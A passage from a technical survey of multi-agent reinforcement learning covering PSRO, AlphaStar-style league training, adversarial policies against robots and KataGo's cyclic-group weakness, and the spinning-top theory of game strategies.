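| Laser tag, large map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 1% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | −1% |

The percentages are calculated from the scores in the table. For the medium map, Lanctot and colleagues report 62.5% and 8.2%, which don't match their own averages.

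In laser tag, the loss for independent learners grew with map size, as each player saw a smaller part of the map. DCH cut the loss by 28 percentage points on the small map and 57 on the large one, where the score with agents from other runs nearly tripled. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On the large map, the loss was 25% with three levels, 16% with five and 15% with ten. Without the mixture, the top-level policy had a higher loss on the small and medium maps (15% and 27%) but a slightly lower one on the large map (12%).

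In gathering and pathfind, where independent learners could already play with agents from other runs, DCH agents scored lower than independent learners with both their own partners and new ones. In pathfind, the drops were 17% with their own partners and 14% with new ones.

Laser tag is neither zero-sum nor cooperative, since a tag earns one player a point without taking any from the other. The combined score therefore counts all the tags in a game, and a drop means that players tagged unfamiliar opponents less often. Presumably each agent had learned to hunt one particular opponent, and practice against a mixture taught it to hunt others, a skill that doesn't depend on a shared convention. Pathfind was the only game that always rewarded the players together, and its scores barely dropped with unfamiliar partners, so PSRO had little to repair. The experiment shows that varied opponents can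 prevent over-specialization, but it doesn't test whether PSRO can reconcile incompatible conventions.

### Why this does not settle cooperative games

Two PSRO runs can find different equilibria. This is harmless in a two-player zero-sum game, where equilibrium policies are interchangeable, but not in a cooperative one.

In the lever game with nine levers worth 1 point and one worth 0.9, PSRO starts with two players who pull levers at random. Against a random partner, each of the nine better levers earns 0.1 on average and the 0.9 lever earns 0.09. The best response is therefore any of the nine, and the choice among them is arbitrary. If both players add lever 4, the best equilibrium of the table is for both to pull it. No other policy does better, so the algorithm stops with a perfect score and zero exploitability. Another run may stop at lever 7 with the same results. Players from these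 two runs score nothing together, but exploitability does not detect this because it measures only what a player could gain against its own run's mixture.

Fictitious play has the same limitation. Lanctot and colleagues note that it also converges in cooperative games, but where it converges can depend on the starting point. In the three-action game from the first section, if both players start with the first action, they keep playing it because it is the best response to itself. The same happens if they start with the second action.

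One proposal in the survey by Bighashdel and colleagues is to find all the equilibria of the payoff table and train a response to each. This would reveal more of the available conventions, but a player would still have to find out which one its partner follows. Another variant, Joint PSRO, uses correlated equilibria, in which players base their actions on a shared random signal. It chooses among these equilibria by a fixed rule, favouring the one that spreads probability most evenly. In the lever game, such a signal could assign both players the same lever, so they would always match, but two strangers who don't receive the same signal would still have to guess.

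## League training in StarCraft II and later systems

Fictitious play and PSRO train every new policy to beat a mixture of earlier ones. League training instead trains some agents to expose weaknesses in other agents, even with strategies that would lose to most opponents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced the method with AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II.

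In StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. They gather resources, construct buildings and train armies, and a player with no buildings left loses. Each player controls one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) with different units and buildings, and sees only the parts of the map near their own units. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, each chosen from roughly $10^{26}$ possibilities.

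According to *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's own summary of the project, StarCraft strategies often beat each other in cycles, and even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents. DeepMind compares an exploiter to a friend who helps a player train by using one particular strategy against them. The practice is useful even if the friend can't beat anyone else.

### Main agents and exploiters

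The league consists of learning agents and the frozen copies they save during training. Vinyals and colleagues call both players. Main agents are the ones meant for use after training. Main exploiters search for weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters search for strategies that no player in the league can beat. All three types start from a supervised agent, a network trained to imitate human games.

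| Learning agent | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | Return to the supervised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% difficult past players | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents and their past copies | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
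| League exploiter | All past players | When it beats every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | With 25% probability after every copy |

The difficult past players are old main exploiters and copies of main agents that the agent can no longer beat. If there are none, the agent uses that 15% for self-play.

The resets make exploiters more varied. An exploiter that never restarted would probably keep getting better at exploiting the first weakness it found, whereas one that restarts from human-like play may find another. But a newly reset main exploiter is much weaker than the main agents and would learn little from losing every game. So while it wins less than 20% of the time, it plays half its games against past copies of the main agents, mostly those near its own level.

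Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, for 12 learning agents in total. Each agent trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's machine-learning chips, with 16,000 games running at once. At the reported speed of 50,000 steps per second, a copy of each main agent was added to the league about every 11 hours. By the end, the league had almost 900 players.

### Choosing opponents

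As the league grows, a strong agent beats most of the old players almost every time, so choosing opponents evenly wastes many games. Vinyals and colleagues instead use prioritised fictitious self-play, which chooses past player $B$ with probability

$$P(B) = \frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_{C} f(x_C)},$$

where $x_B$ is the learning agent's win rate against $B$ and the sum covers all the candidates. The weighting function $f$ has two versions:

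$$f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p, \qquad f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x).$$

The first favours the opponents that beat the agent most often, and a larger $p$ strengthens this preference. The second favours evenly matched opponents. The table shows how often an agent would meet each of three players under the different rules.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's win rate | 90% | 50% | 20% |
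| Equal chances | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| $f_{\text{hard}}$ with $p = 1$ | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| $f_{\text{hard}}$ with $p = 2$ | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| $f_{\text{var}}$ | 18% | 50% | 32% |

By default, agents use $f_{\text{hard}}$. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use $f_{\text{var}}$, because games against much stronger opponents teach them little.

The difference matters most when a single exploiter has found a weakness. Suppose a main agent wins 95% of its games against 899 players and 10% against one exploiter. If opponents were sampled uniformly, it would meet the exploiter in about 0.1% of its games, and losing those games would barely lower its average score. With $f_{\text{hard}}$, it meets the exploiter in 2% of games if $p = 1$ and 26% if $p = 2$. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as moving from the best average result towards the best worst-case result.

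A player that the agent always beats has zero weight under $f_{\text{hard}}$. If the agent later forgets how to beat that player, its win rate against the player falls, and the player can be chosen as an opponent again. The program keeps updating its table of win rates to detect such changes. It doesn't have to compute an equilibrium from this table, as PSRO with equilibrium mixtures does, but Vinyals and colleagues offer no proof that the league approaches an equilibrium.

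### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the method in smaller experiments on a single map, with Protoss playing Protoss and at most 10 billion training steps. They rated the main agents by Elo, a measure of playing strength calculated from game results.

They also compared whole leagues by relative population performance, the share of games that league $A$ wins against league $B$ when both use their best mixture of players. It equals $p_A^{\top} P_{AB}\, p_B$, where $P_{AB}$ is the table of win rates between the two leagues' players, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the equilibrium mixtures for that table.

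| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Both kinds of exploiter helped, but two details may have made their benefit look larger than it was. The opponents used to measure Elo included 20 early league exploiters from the full AlphaStar league, and a main agent that had trained with league exploiters would be better prepared for them. A league with exploiters also has more agents learning at once, so if every agent had the same step limit, that league would get more training in total.

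The same training-budget issue arises in *FightLadder* (2024), which compares fictitious self-play, PSRO and league training in fighting games. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning* includes this comparison as a chapter. Fictitious self-play and PSRO both train a single agent for each side of the screen, while league training trains four: a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters. If every agent trained for the same number of steps, league training would use four times as many steps as either of the other methods.

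In another experiment, Vinyals and colleagues trained only main agents and varied the method for choosing opponents. The last column shows each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, equal chances | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
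| Half prioritised, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play alone gave almost the highest Elo, but the agent typically lost more than half its games to some earlier version of itself. Training only against past versions prevented this forgetting but produced much weaker agents. Combining the two prevented most of the forgetting without lowering the rating. This experiment used no exploiters.

In the full league, the main agents improved steadily and beat a growing share of 17 held-out agents. Vinyals and colleagues had trained each held-out agent separately to follow a particular strategy. The league's equilibrium mixture consisted mostly of recent players, which suggests that the main agents were not cycling through the same strategies.

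Exploiters, by contrast, were often part of rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Counting only win rates of at least 70%, the researchers found about 3 million cycles that included an exploiter and about 200 among main agents alone. Most players were exploiters, so more groups of three included one, but this explains only a small part of the difference.

### AlphaStar against people

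AlphaStar then played on Battle.net, the game's official online service, under anonymous accounts. The agents saw the game through a camera view like a human player's and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. The final Protoss agent won 25 of its 30 games, and the Terran and Zerg agents each won 18 of 30. All three reached Grandmaster, the top rank, and were rated above 99.8% of ranked players.

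The supervised agent had a higher rating than 84% of players, so reinforcement learning in the league brought a large improvement. Vinyals and colleagues did not use Battle.net to test an agent trained in a league without exploiters, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from the exploiters.

The ratings are also weak evidence of how AlphaStar would do against someone who had studied it. Opponents didn't know whom they were playing, and the researchers cut one round of testing short when players identified the accounts. They note that such games don't directly measure how easily a person could exploit the agent by playing it repeatedly. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional who had played an earlier version, said he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses.

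### When exploiters cannot keep up

The main exploiters became less successful as AlphaStar's training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. But the exploiters could also have done worse because they no longer had time to find the remaining weaknesses. Attempts to reproduce the league with fewer resources support this explanation.

Working at Tencent, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) copied AlphaStar's league in *TStarBot-X*, using only Zerg players on one map. Their system generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. In several repeated runs, the main agent settled within days on one of two simple early attacks, and the whole league used few kinds of units.

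The researchers partly blame the exploiters' resets. AlphaStar's exploiters could become competitive again within one training period, but the same number of steps would have taken this smaller system more than ten days. Shorter periods left the exploiters too weak to challenge the main agent, and the gap grew because the main agent was never reset. Their supervised agent was also weaker than AlphaStar's, so each new exploiter started further behind. With only one race, there were also fewer strategies to discover.

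To address this, they gave exploiters better starting points. They fine-tuned the supervised agent on six sets of human games, each featuring a particular unit or strategy, and started six of the eight exploiters from the resulting agents. After each training period, an exploiter could also continue from one of its own past copies instead of starting over. It continued from the copy whose win rate against the main agent was closest to 50%, among those between 20% and 50%, and started over only if there was none. Always continuing from the most successful copy had worked badly in trials. If training periods were too short, several strong exploiters with similar strategies joined the league in quick succession and disrupted the main agent's learning.

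In a week-long comparison, the new exploiters used a much wider range of units and made the main agents stronger, but the league's overall performance rose only slightly. Both the main agents and the league improved considerably after the researchers added a penalty that kept each agent close to a copy of itself from about 12 hours earlier.

After up to 57 days of training, the system won all 24 games against two players ranked Master, the level below Grandmaster, and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters. It played without AlphaStar's camera restriction, and no player faced it in more than 13 games.

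### Giving exploiters a direction

Another Tencent team, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, also found that exploiters lost their effect in a copy of AlphaStar's league. They suspect that it becomes too hard to find weaknesses in a strong agent by exploring freely. Their system, ROA-Star, assigns most exploiters a human strategy to try, described by the first 20 units and buildings and by the totals over the game. After each reset, an exploiter receives one of three assignments:

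- In 30% of cases, it starts from the current main agent and practises one of the strategies with which that agent wins most often. The aim is to find weaknesses in the details of play.
- In 50% of cases, it starts from the supervised agent and practises one of the strategies that the main agent follows least accurately. The aim is to find plans that the main agent has neglected.
- In the remaining 20%, it explores freely, as in AlphaStar.

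ROA-Star changed the reward so that exploiters would learn the neglected strategies. AlphaStar's method rewards overall similarity to the target sequence, so exploiters could earn much of the reward by building the common units and skipping the important ones. ROA-Star instead rewards correct steps only up to the first mistake, and adds a training signal for the step the exploiter missed. On six difficult strategies, exploiters that had completed every earlier step also completed the last one 50–80% of the time with the new reward, and never with the old one.

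The second change helps agents respond to what the opponent is doing. Grandmasters have easily beaten AlphaStar with unusual strategies such as the Cannon Rush, an early attack in which a player builds cannons near the opponent's base. According to Huang and colleagues, AlphaStar rarely scouted well enough to see such attacks coming. They trained a network on human games to predict the opponent's hidden units, buildings and research, and gave these predictions to the agents. They also rewarded agents for scouting that made the predictions more accurate.

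The researchers tested this change against agents that each followed one of four fixed strategies. The win rate rose from 22% to 52% against the strategy that had been hardest for the ordinary agent, and by 6 to 10 percentage points against the other three.

The ROA-Star team trained ROA-Star and its own copy of AlphaStar for ten days each, then tested both main agents against every player from the two leagues.

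| | AlphaStar copy | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Lowest win rate against any player | 1% | 44% |

The copy won most of its games but lost almost every game against at least one player, which the average alone would not show. ROA-Star's exploiters also remained competitive with its main agent throughout, which supports the view that the earlier decline came partly from the exploiters' limits. The comparison is less informative about AlphaStar, because the copy had far less computing power and only ten days of training, and Han and colleagues had already shown that the original method works poorly in a small league.

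Huang and colleagues also tested repeated play, which the Battle.net games had not covered. Three professionals each played 20 games against ROA-Star after it had trained for 50 days. They could study recordings during the breaks, and the researchers encouraged them to look for weaknesses. The agent won 10, 12 and 10 of these games. It led all three players at first, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it.

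The researchers conclude that the professionals found no strategy that could consistently beat the agent. But the agent took an early lead and finished tied, so it must have lost more than half of the later games. Twenty games are too few to tell whether its win rate would have kept falling.

### Outside opponents in the league

A league can also get variety by including policies trained with other methods. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) did this for racing drones that fly at up to 22 metres per second. The league has one learning agent and no exploiters. The agent's opponents come from its own checkpoints with 75% probability, and otherwise from a pool of 20 fixed policies.

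Four of the fixed policies had trained alone to fly the fastest lap and ignored other drones. The other 16 were checkpoints from a group of four agents that had trained together. The learning agent's chance of facing its own $k$-th oldest checkpoint was proportional to $k^{0.9}$, so with 55 checkpoints, the newest was about 37 times as likely to appear as the oldest. Training took 27 hours on one graphics processor.

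Racing is partly cooperative, since a collision can put both drones out of the race. The four agents that trained together developed something like a convention, settling on different lines around the track and avoiding each other almost perfectly. When copies of just one of these agents raced each other, they completed only about 60% of the race on average. Four copies of an agent trained by fictitious self-play or in the league completed about 90%.

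The researchers also ran 64,000 simulated races between four drones drawn from five training methods. The table gives average lap times.

| Training method | Lap time (seconds) | Race completion |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4.93 | Usually failed to finish |
| Four agents together | 5.02 | Better than alone, but unreliable with unfamiliar rivals |
| Fictitious self-play | 5.06 | About 80% |
| League | 4.96 | Highest |

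The league agent was almost as fast as the agents trained alone and crashed less often than any other agent. But many of its rivals were trained by the same two methods as the fixed pool of opponents it had practised with, while the fictitious self-play agents had never met such opponents. The races therefore show that practising with reckless and unfamiliar drivers helps against more drivers of those kinds, but they are weaker evidence that it helps against entirely new kinds.

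Races against a human pilot provide some of that evidence. Real drones using the league policy raced Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, five times one-on-one and four times with three drones against him. On average, the drones completed 100% of the one-on-one races and about 92% of the group races, compared with 53% and 58% for Schaepper. They finished ahead of him in nearly every race. The drones received the exact position and speed of every drone from a tracking system, whereas Schaepper flew using an onboard camera.

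Training against outside opponents had a drawback in one card game. *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) trained agents to play two-player Exploding Kittens, in which a player who draws the exploding card without a card to defuse it loses. The training pool contained the agent's own checkpoints and up to 30 fixed opponents, and the program usually chose among them with $f_{\text{var}}$. As checkpoints accumulate, the program chooses fixed opponents less often, so one version required it to choose them at least 40% of the time. That version was otherwise the same as the basic one.

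| Version | Against random play | Against a rule-based program | Against two language models | Average place among 20 trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 89.7% | 95.4% | 85.2% | 14.0 |
| With guaranteed fixed opponents | 93.9% | 97.3% | 92.7% | 17.7 |

The version with guaranteed fixed opponents did better against all the outsiders but worse against other trained agents. Only the language models were new to it, because its training pool included the random player and the rule-based program. The language models were weak players, and one did no better than random play. Ananda Kumar trained each version from only one random seed, so the loss of about four places could be due to chance.

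The study also shows a limit of prioritised sampling, which can't supply an equal opponent if the pool contains none. The function $f_{\text{var}}$ is meant to favour even games, but late in training the five agents that used one of the study's two learning algorithms won between 66% and 82% of their games. These win rates are somewhat inflated because the learning agent always moved first in training, which is an advantage.

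### When the scoring rule picks the winner

In drone racing, the agents trained alone took the largest share of first places, even though they failed to finish most races. They would win a contest that counts only victories, but would lose to the league agent if the scoring rewarded consistent finishes.

The same problem occurred in the card game without any crashes. Ananda Kumar had each of 50 agents play 500 games against every other agent, then ranked them by an Elo-type rating and by how many opponents they beat in more than half of their games. The top-rated agent won 58.5% of its games but ranked eighth by opponents beaten, with 38 of 49. Another agent won 57.0% of its games and beat 47 opponents.

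The first agent won 76% of games against its easiest opponent but only 37% against its hardest. The second won at least 49% against every opponent. Selecting for average win rate would favor the first agent, while selecting for worst-case performance, which $f_{\text{hard}}$ emphasizes in training, would favor the second.

No ranking could place every one of these agents above all the agents it beat. Among the top 20, 15% of all groups of three formed a cycle, in which A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. If every match were decided at random, 25% would. Some of the cycles may come from close matches decided by chance, but in 26 of the 190 pairs, the lower-rated agent clearly won.

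## Weaknesses that survive self-play and league training

A policy can beat nearly every opponent in its league and still lose to one that the league never produced. To look for such an opponent, researchers freeze the policy (the victim) and train a new policy (the adversary) only to beat it. Like an exploiter in AlphaStar's league, the adversary doesn't have to play well against anyone else. Unlike the league's main agents, the frozen victim can't adapt, so the adversary can keep training against it for as long as the researchers' budget allows.

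Freezing the victim turns the game into an ordinary single-agent problem. If the victim takes action $a_v$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi_v(a_v \mid s)$, then the adversary's action $a$ leads to state $s'$ with probability

$$T_{\text{adv}}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{a_v} \pi_v(a_v \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, a_v),$$

where $T$ gives the transition probabilities of the original game. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then search for a best response.

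The adversary's score is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and perfect play by both sides gives an expected score of 0. An adversary that wins 97% of its games and loses the rest averages 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, so the victim's exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a maximum of 1. A failed attack proves much less, because a stronger adversary might still succeed. This test suits zero-sum games, but in cooperative games the adversary also has to be rational, as in Lauffer and colleagues' attacks.

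### Robots that win by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) ran this test on simulated robots that other researchers had trained to compete one-on-one. The robots had trained against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps, so they already had the protection that comes from training against past checkpoints. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of that number.

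In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker never stands up but falls to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually falls over without being touched. To find out why, the researchers tested a runner whose input always showed the blocker in a typical starting position. The table gives the blocker's win rate.

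| Blocker | Against the ordinary runner | Against a runner that can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

A runner that can't see its opponent does worse against a normal blocker but is almost completely protected from the adversary. The adversary therefore wins by influencing what the runner observes, not by getting in its way. Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the adversary's wins, since blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of their games.

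The attack was weaker in sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses. One adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. It beat one of three victims 88% of the time but did worse than normal opponents against the other two. The attack was weaker still with four-legged robots, whose bodies give the adversary fewer joint positions to manipulate.

Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against its adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. A runner that practised only against the adversary forgot how to play a normal blocker. Mixing in normal blockers prevented most of this forgetting. But new adversaries trained against the improved runners won at least as often as the original had. They did so by lying on the ground and tripping the runners.

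### The cyclic weakness in KataGo

These robots were not especially skilled. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether stronger policies also have such weaknesses, using KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learns by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores the consequences of those moves. The amount of search is measured in visits per move, roughly the number of positions the program examines.

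The adversary also uses a tree search, but it predicts its opponent's moves with KataGo's network, because its own network would predict moves that avoid the trap. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal weights. They started the adversary from a random network and trained it against early KataGo checkpoints, then stronger ones.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% of KataGo's training budget. It led KataGo to end the game by passing while the adversary's stones still stood in KataGo's territory. Under the computer rules that KataGo had trained on, that territory earned no points. A rule against passing too early stopped this attack completely, so the researchers trained another adversary against the corrected program.

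That second adversary exploits a more serious weakness. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and connected stones form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring around a smaller group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before it loses the ring.

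| KataGo's search (visits per move) | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. More search helps, but it is not a practical solution, because at 10 million visits a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

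Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Rating KataGo against ordinary opponents would not reveal this weakness.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, discusses the likely cause in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, a March 2026 interview. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, that the opponent can't fill. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real by counting how many of its four diagonal points the opponent holds. This shortcut fails when a group loops back on itself. Such loops are rare in training games, so the network seems to apply patterns that work for ordinary groups. People also find the exception confusing at first but usually understand it after a few examples.

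### Other programs and human attackers

The adversary trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's moves, and its general play is too weak to win by other means.

People transferred the attack much more successfully. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server over 90% of the time, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

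An attacker can therefore learn the trick from an open program and use it on a closed one. Wang and colleagues also report that another team independently trained an adversary against a private copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program. The adversary won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

### Attempts to repair it

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against this network, and the adversary won 47% of games with a slightly different version of the attack when the network used 4,096 visits.

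In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks from the same programme and two other defences. One was a nine-round arms race. In each round, they trained the victim until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new victim. The victim played 18% of its games against the frozen adversary and the rest against itself.

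The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, while a transformer can relate distant points directly. If convolutional networks evaluate rings incorrectly because they process the board locally, a transformer might do better. The researchers trained the transformer by self-play until it reached roughly the level of the best human players. The table shows how new adversaries did against each defence.

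| Defence | Type of attack | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary in the series | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | Cyclic | 512 | 81% |
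| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | Cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, expecting to capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture, and a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its input marks the moves the rule forbids.

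After nine rounds, the victim could beat all the earlier adversaries, but its defence didn't work against new variants of the attack. The variants differ in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. People find all of them about equally easy to defend against.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the convolutional design is not the cause and suspect self-play, because an opponent that makes the same misjudgement does not expose the error. Self-play can't be the whole explanation. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional network only on games between strong human players. On 24 recorded games of the cyclic adversary, its "attack probability" was 70%, compared with 24% for a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers and was trained on the same human games.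 Rings are presumably rare in human games too, so a lack of examples could explain both results. The improvement was also measured only against a fixed attack, and the researchers did not train a new adversary against their network, which is the test that the earlier defences failed.

Wu told Go Magic that by 2026 KataGo correctly judged the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because it had trained on many hand-made examples. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Groups vary in size, in the number of empty points around them and in how they interact with other groups, so there are too many combinations to cover with examples.

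KataGo has since released its own transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports stronger analysis and fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but gives no results against cyclic attacks. Published ratings don't measure resistance to these attacks either, because they come from games between KataGo networks. According to KataGo's training site, this may also inflate the ratings.

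### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers a theory of how many opponents a program would need to train against to avoid such weaknesses. In this theory, the strategies in a game form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents general skill, and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom because there are few ways to lose to everyone, and narrow at the tip because the strongest players win mostly through skill. In between are many styles that each beat some and lose to others.

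To show how wide the middle can be, they use a construction much like the handshakes that spoil cooperative partner pools. Suppose each player can send $n$ bits through its opening moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. Then $2^n$ strategies can each have their own number. Each strategy announces its number and reads its opponent's, and both then play out the result that a table prescribes for that pair. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one cycle through all the strategies.

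Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Ten bits are enough for a cycle of 1,024 strategies, which is more than the number of players in AlphaStar's final league. No league could include every strategy, but Czarnecki and colleagues argue that this isn't necessary.

In the simplest version of their theory, the strategies form layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Cycles occur only within a layer. A program keeps a population of fixed size and repeatedly replaces one member with a strategy that beats all the current members. At worst, the population fills with every strategy in its layer, and any strategy that beats them all must then come from a higher layer. The population is therefore certain to reach the top if it has at least as many strategies as the largest layer it still has to pass through.

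If this is right, training should cycle through strategies without improving when the population is too small, and succeed once the population passes a critical size. That size should shrink as the players improve, and a program that starts from human-like play should need fewer opponents because it starts above the widest part.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested this on samples of about 1,000 players per game, mostly tree-search programs with different settings. They started each population with the weakest players in the sample, then repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest player that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, while those above a critical size reached the best strategies in almost all the real games. In an artificial game built entirely from cycles, no population was large enough.

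Records of human games also fit the shape. *JiangJun* (2023) found the shape in online games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess). *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) used human chess data to test the link between the shape and population size, and found that the size of the largest group of mutually cycling strategies doesn't always give the minimum population size.

KataGo is a difficult case for the theory that strong players reliably beat weak ones, because it defeats professionals but loses to a program that amateurs can beat. Wang and colleagues cite this as significant cycling at a level of skill where the theory predicts little. A looser version of the theory, which ranks whole groups of strategies by their best mixtures, allows individual upsets, but under that version a highly ranked policy can still lose to strategies ranked below it. The simulated samples would also have missed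 this kind of upset, since they contained no players trained to beat one particular opponent.

### Why a league can miss a weakness

Even a large enough population helps only if training finds the right opponents. Exploiters are only approximate best responses, so a victim can look robust because its exploiter trained poorly. In the Go arms race, three of the nine adversaries did poorly against the victims they had trained to beat. The last adversary then beat all the victims, including those three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier adversaries got stuck in training and that their victims were no more robust than the last victim.

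An adversary's starting point also affects which attacks it finds. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from an early version of the cyclic adversary, before its strategy was fully formed. Starting from finished cyclic adversaries led to further cyclic attacks. AlphaStar's exploiters start from human-like play, which probably makes them less likely to find strategies that no person would try. For example, an adversary that wins by lying on the ground would be hard to reach from human-like play.

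The attacks on KataGo are direct evidence only about self-play, since KataGo never trained in a league. Wang and colleagues suggest that PSRO or an AlphaStar-style league might be more robust, though either would take more compute. Neither they nor Tseng's team tested this in Go.

### What ordinary training does achieve

Self-play removes many weaknesses. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) measured this in Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, by training new opponents against frozen checkpoints of the self-play agent Solly. These opponents gained about 1 point per round against an early checkpoint, but only about 0.25 against later ones. Part of this drop may reflect the limits of the attacking algorithm, and the remaining 0.25 shows that Solly was still exploitable.

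KataGo's weakness was also hard to find. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their attack. Their method was demanding for a first attacker because it needed thousands of processor-days and unlimited access to a frozen copy of the network, but later attackers could learn the attack from game records.

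Defences also made new attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the table won only 4% of games against the nine-round victim at 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had won 97% against undefended KataGo at the same number of visits. AlphaStar's main agents likewise became stronger when exploiters joined their league.

Training against a known attack also takes little computing power compared with finding a new one, which took 18 times as much in the nine-round experiment. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, if researchers can find a faster way to produce varied ones. They also suggest letting the victim keep learning after release, so that an adversary no longer has a fixed target.

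## Human data in the pool of partners and opponents

A pool or league built by self-play contains only the conventions that training finds, and people may follow different ones. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest example. Agents that invent their own language would almost certainly not arrive at English, however long they trained. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to bring human play, or assumptions about it, into training.

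### Imitating people

Behavioural cloning play, the method behind the human-trained agents in Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked study, has two steps. A network $\pi_\theta$ first learns to predict what people did in recorded games, by maximizing

$$\sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

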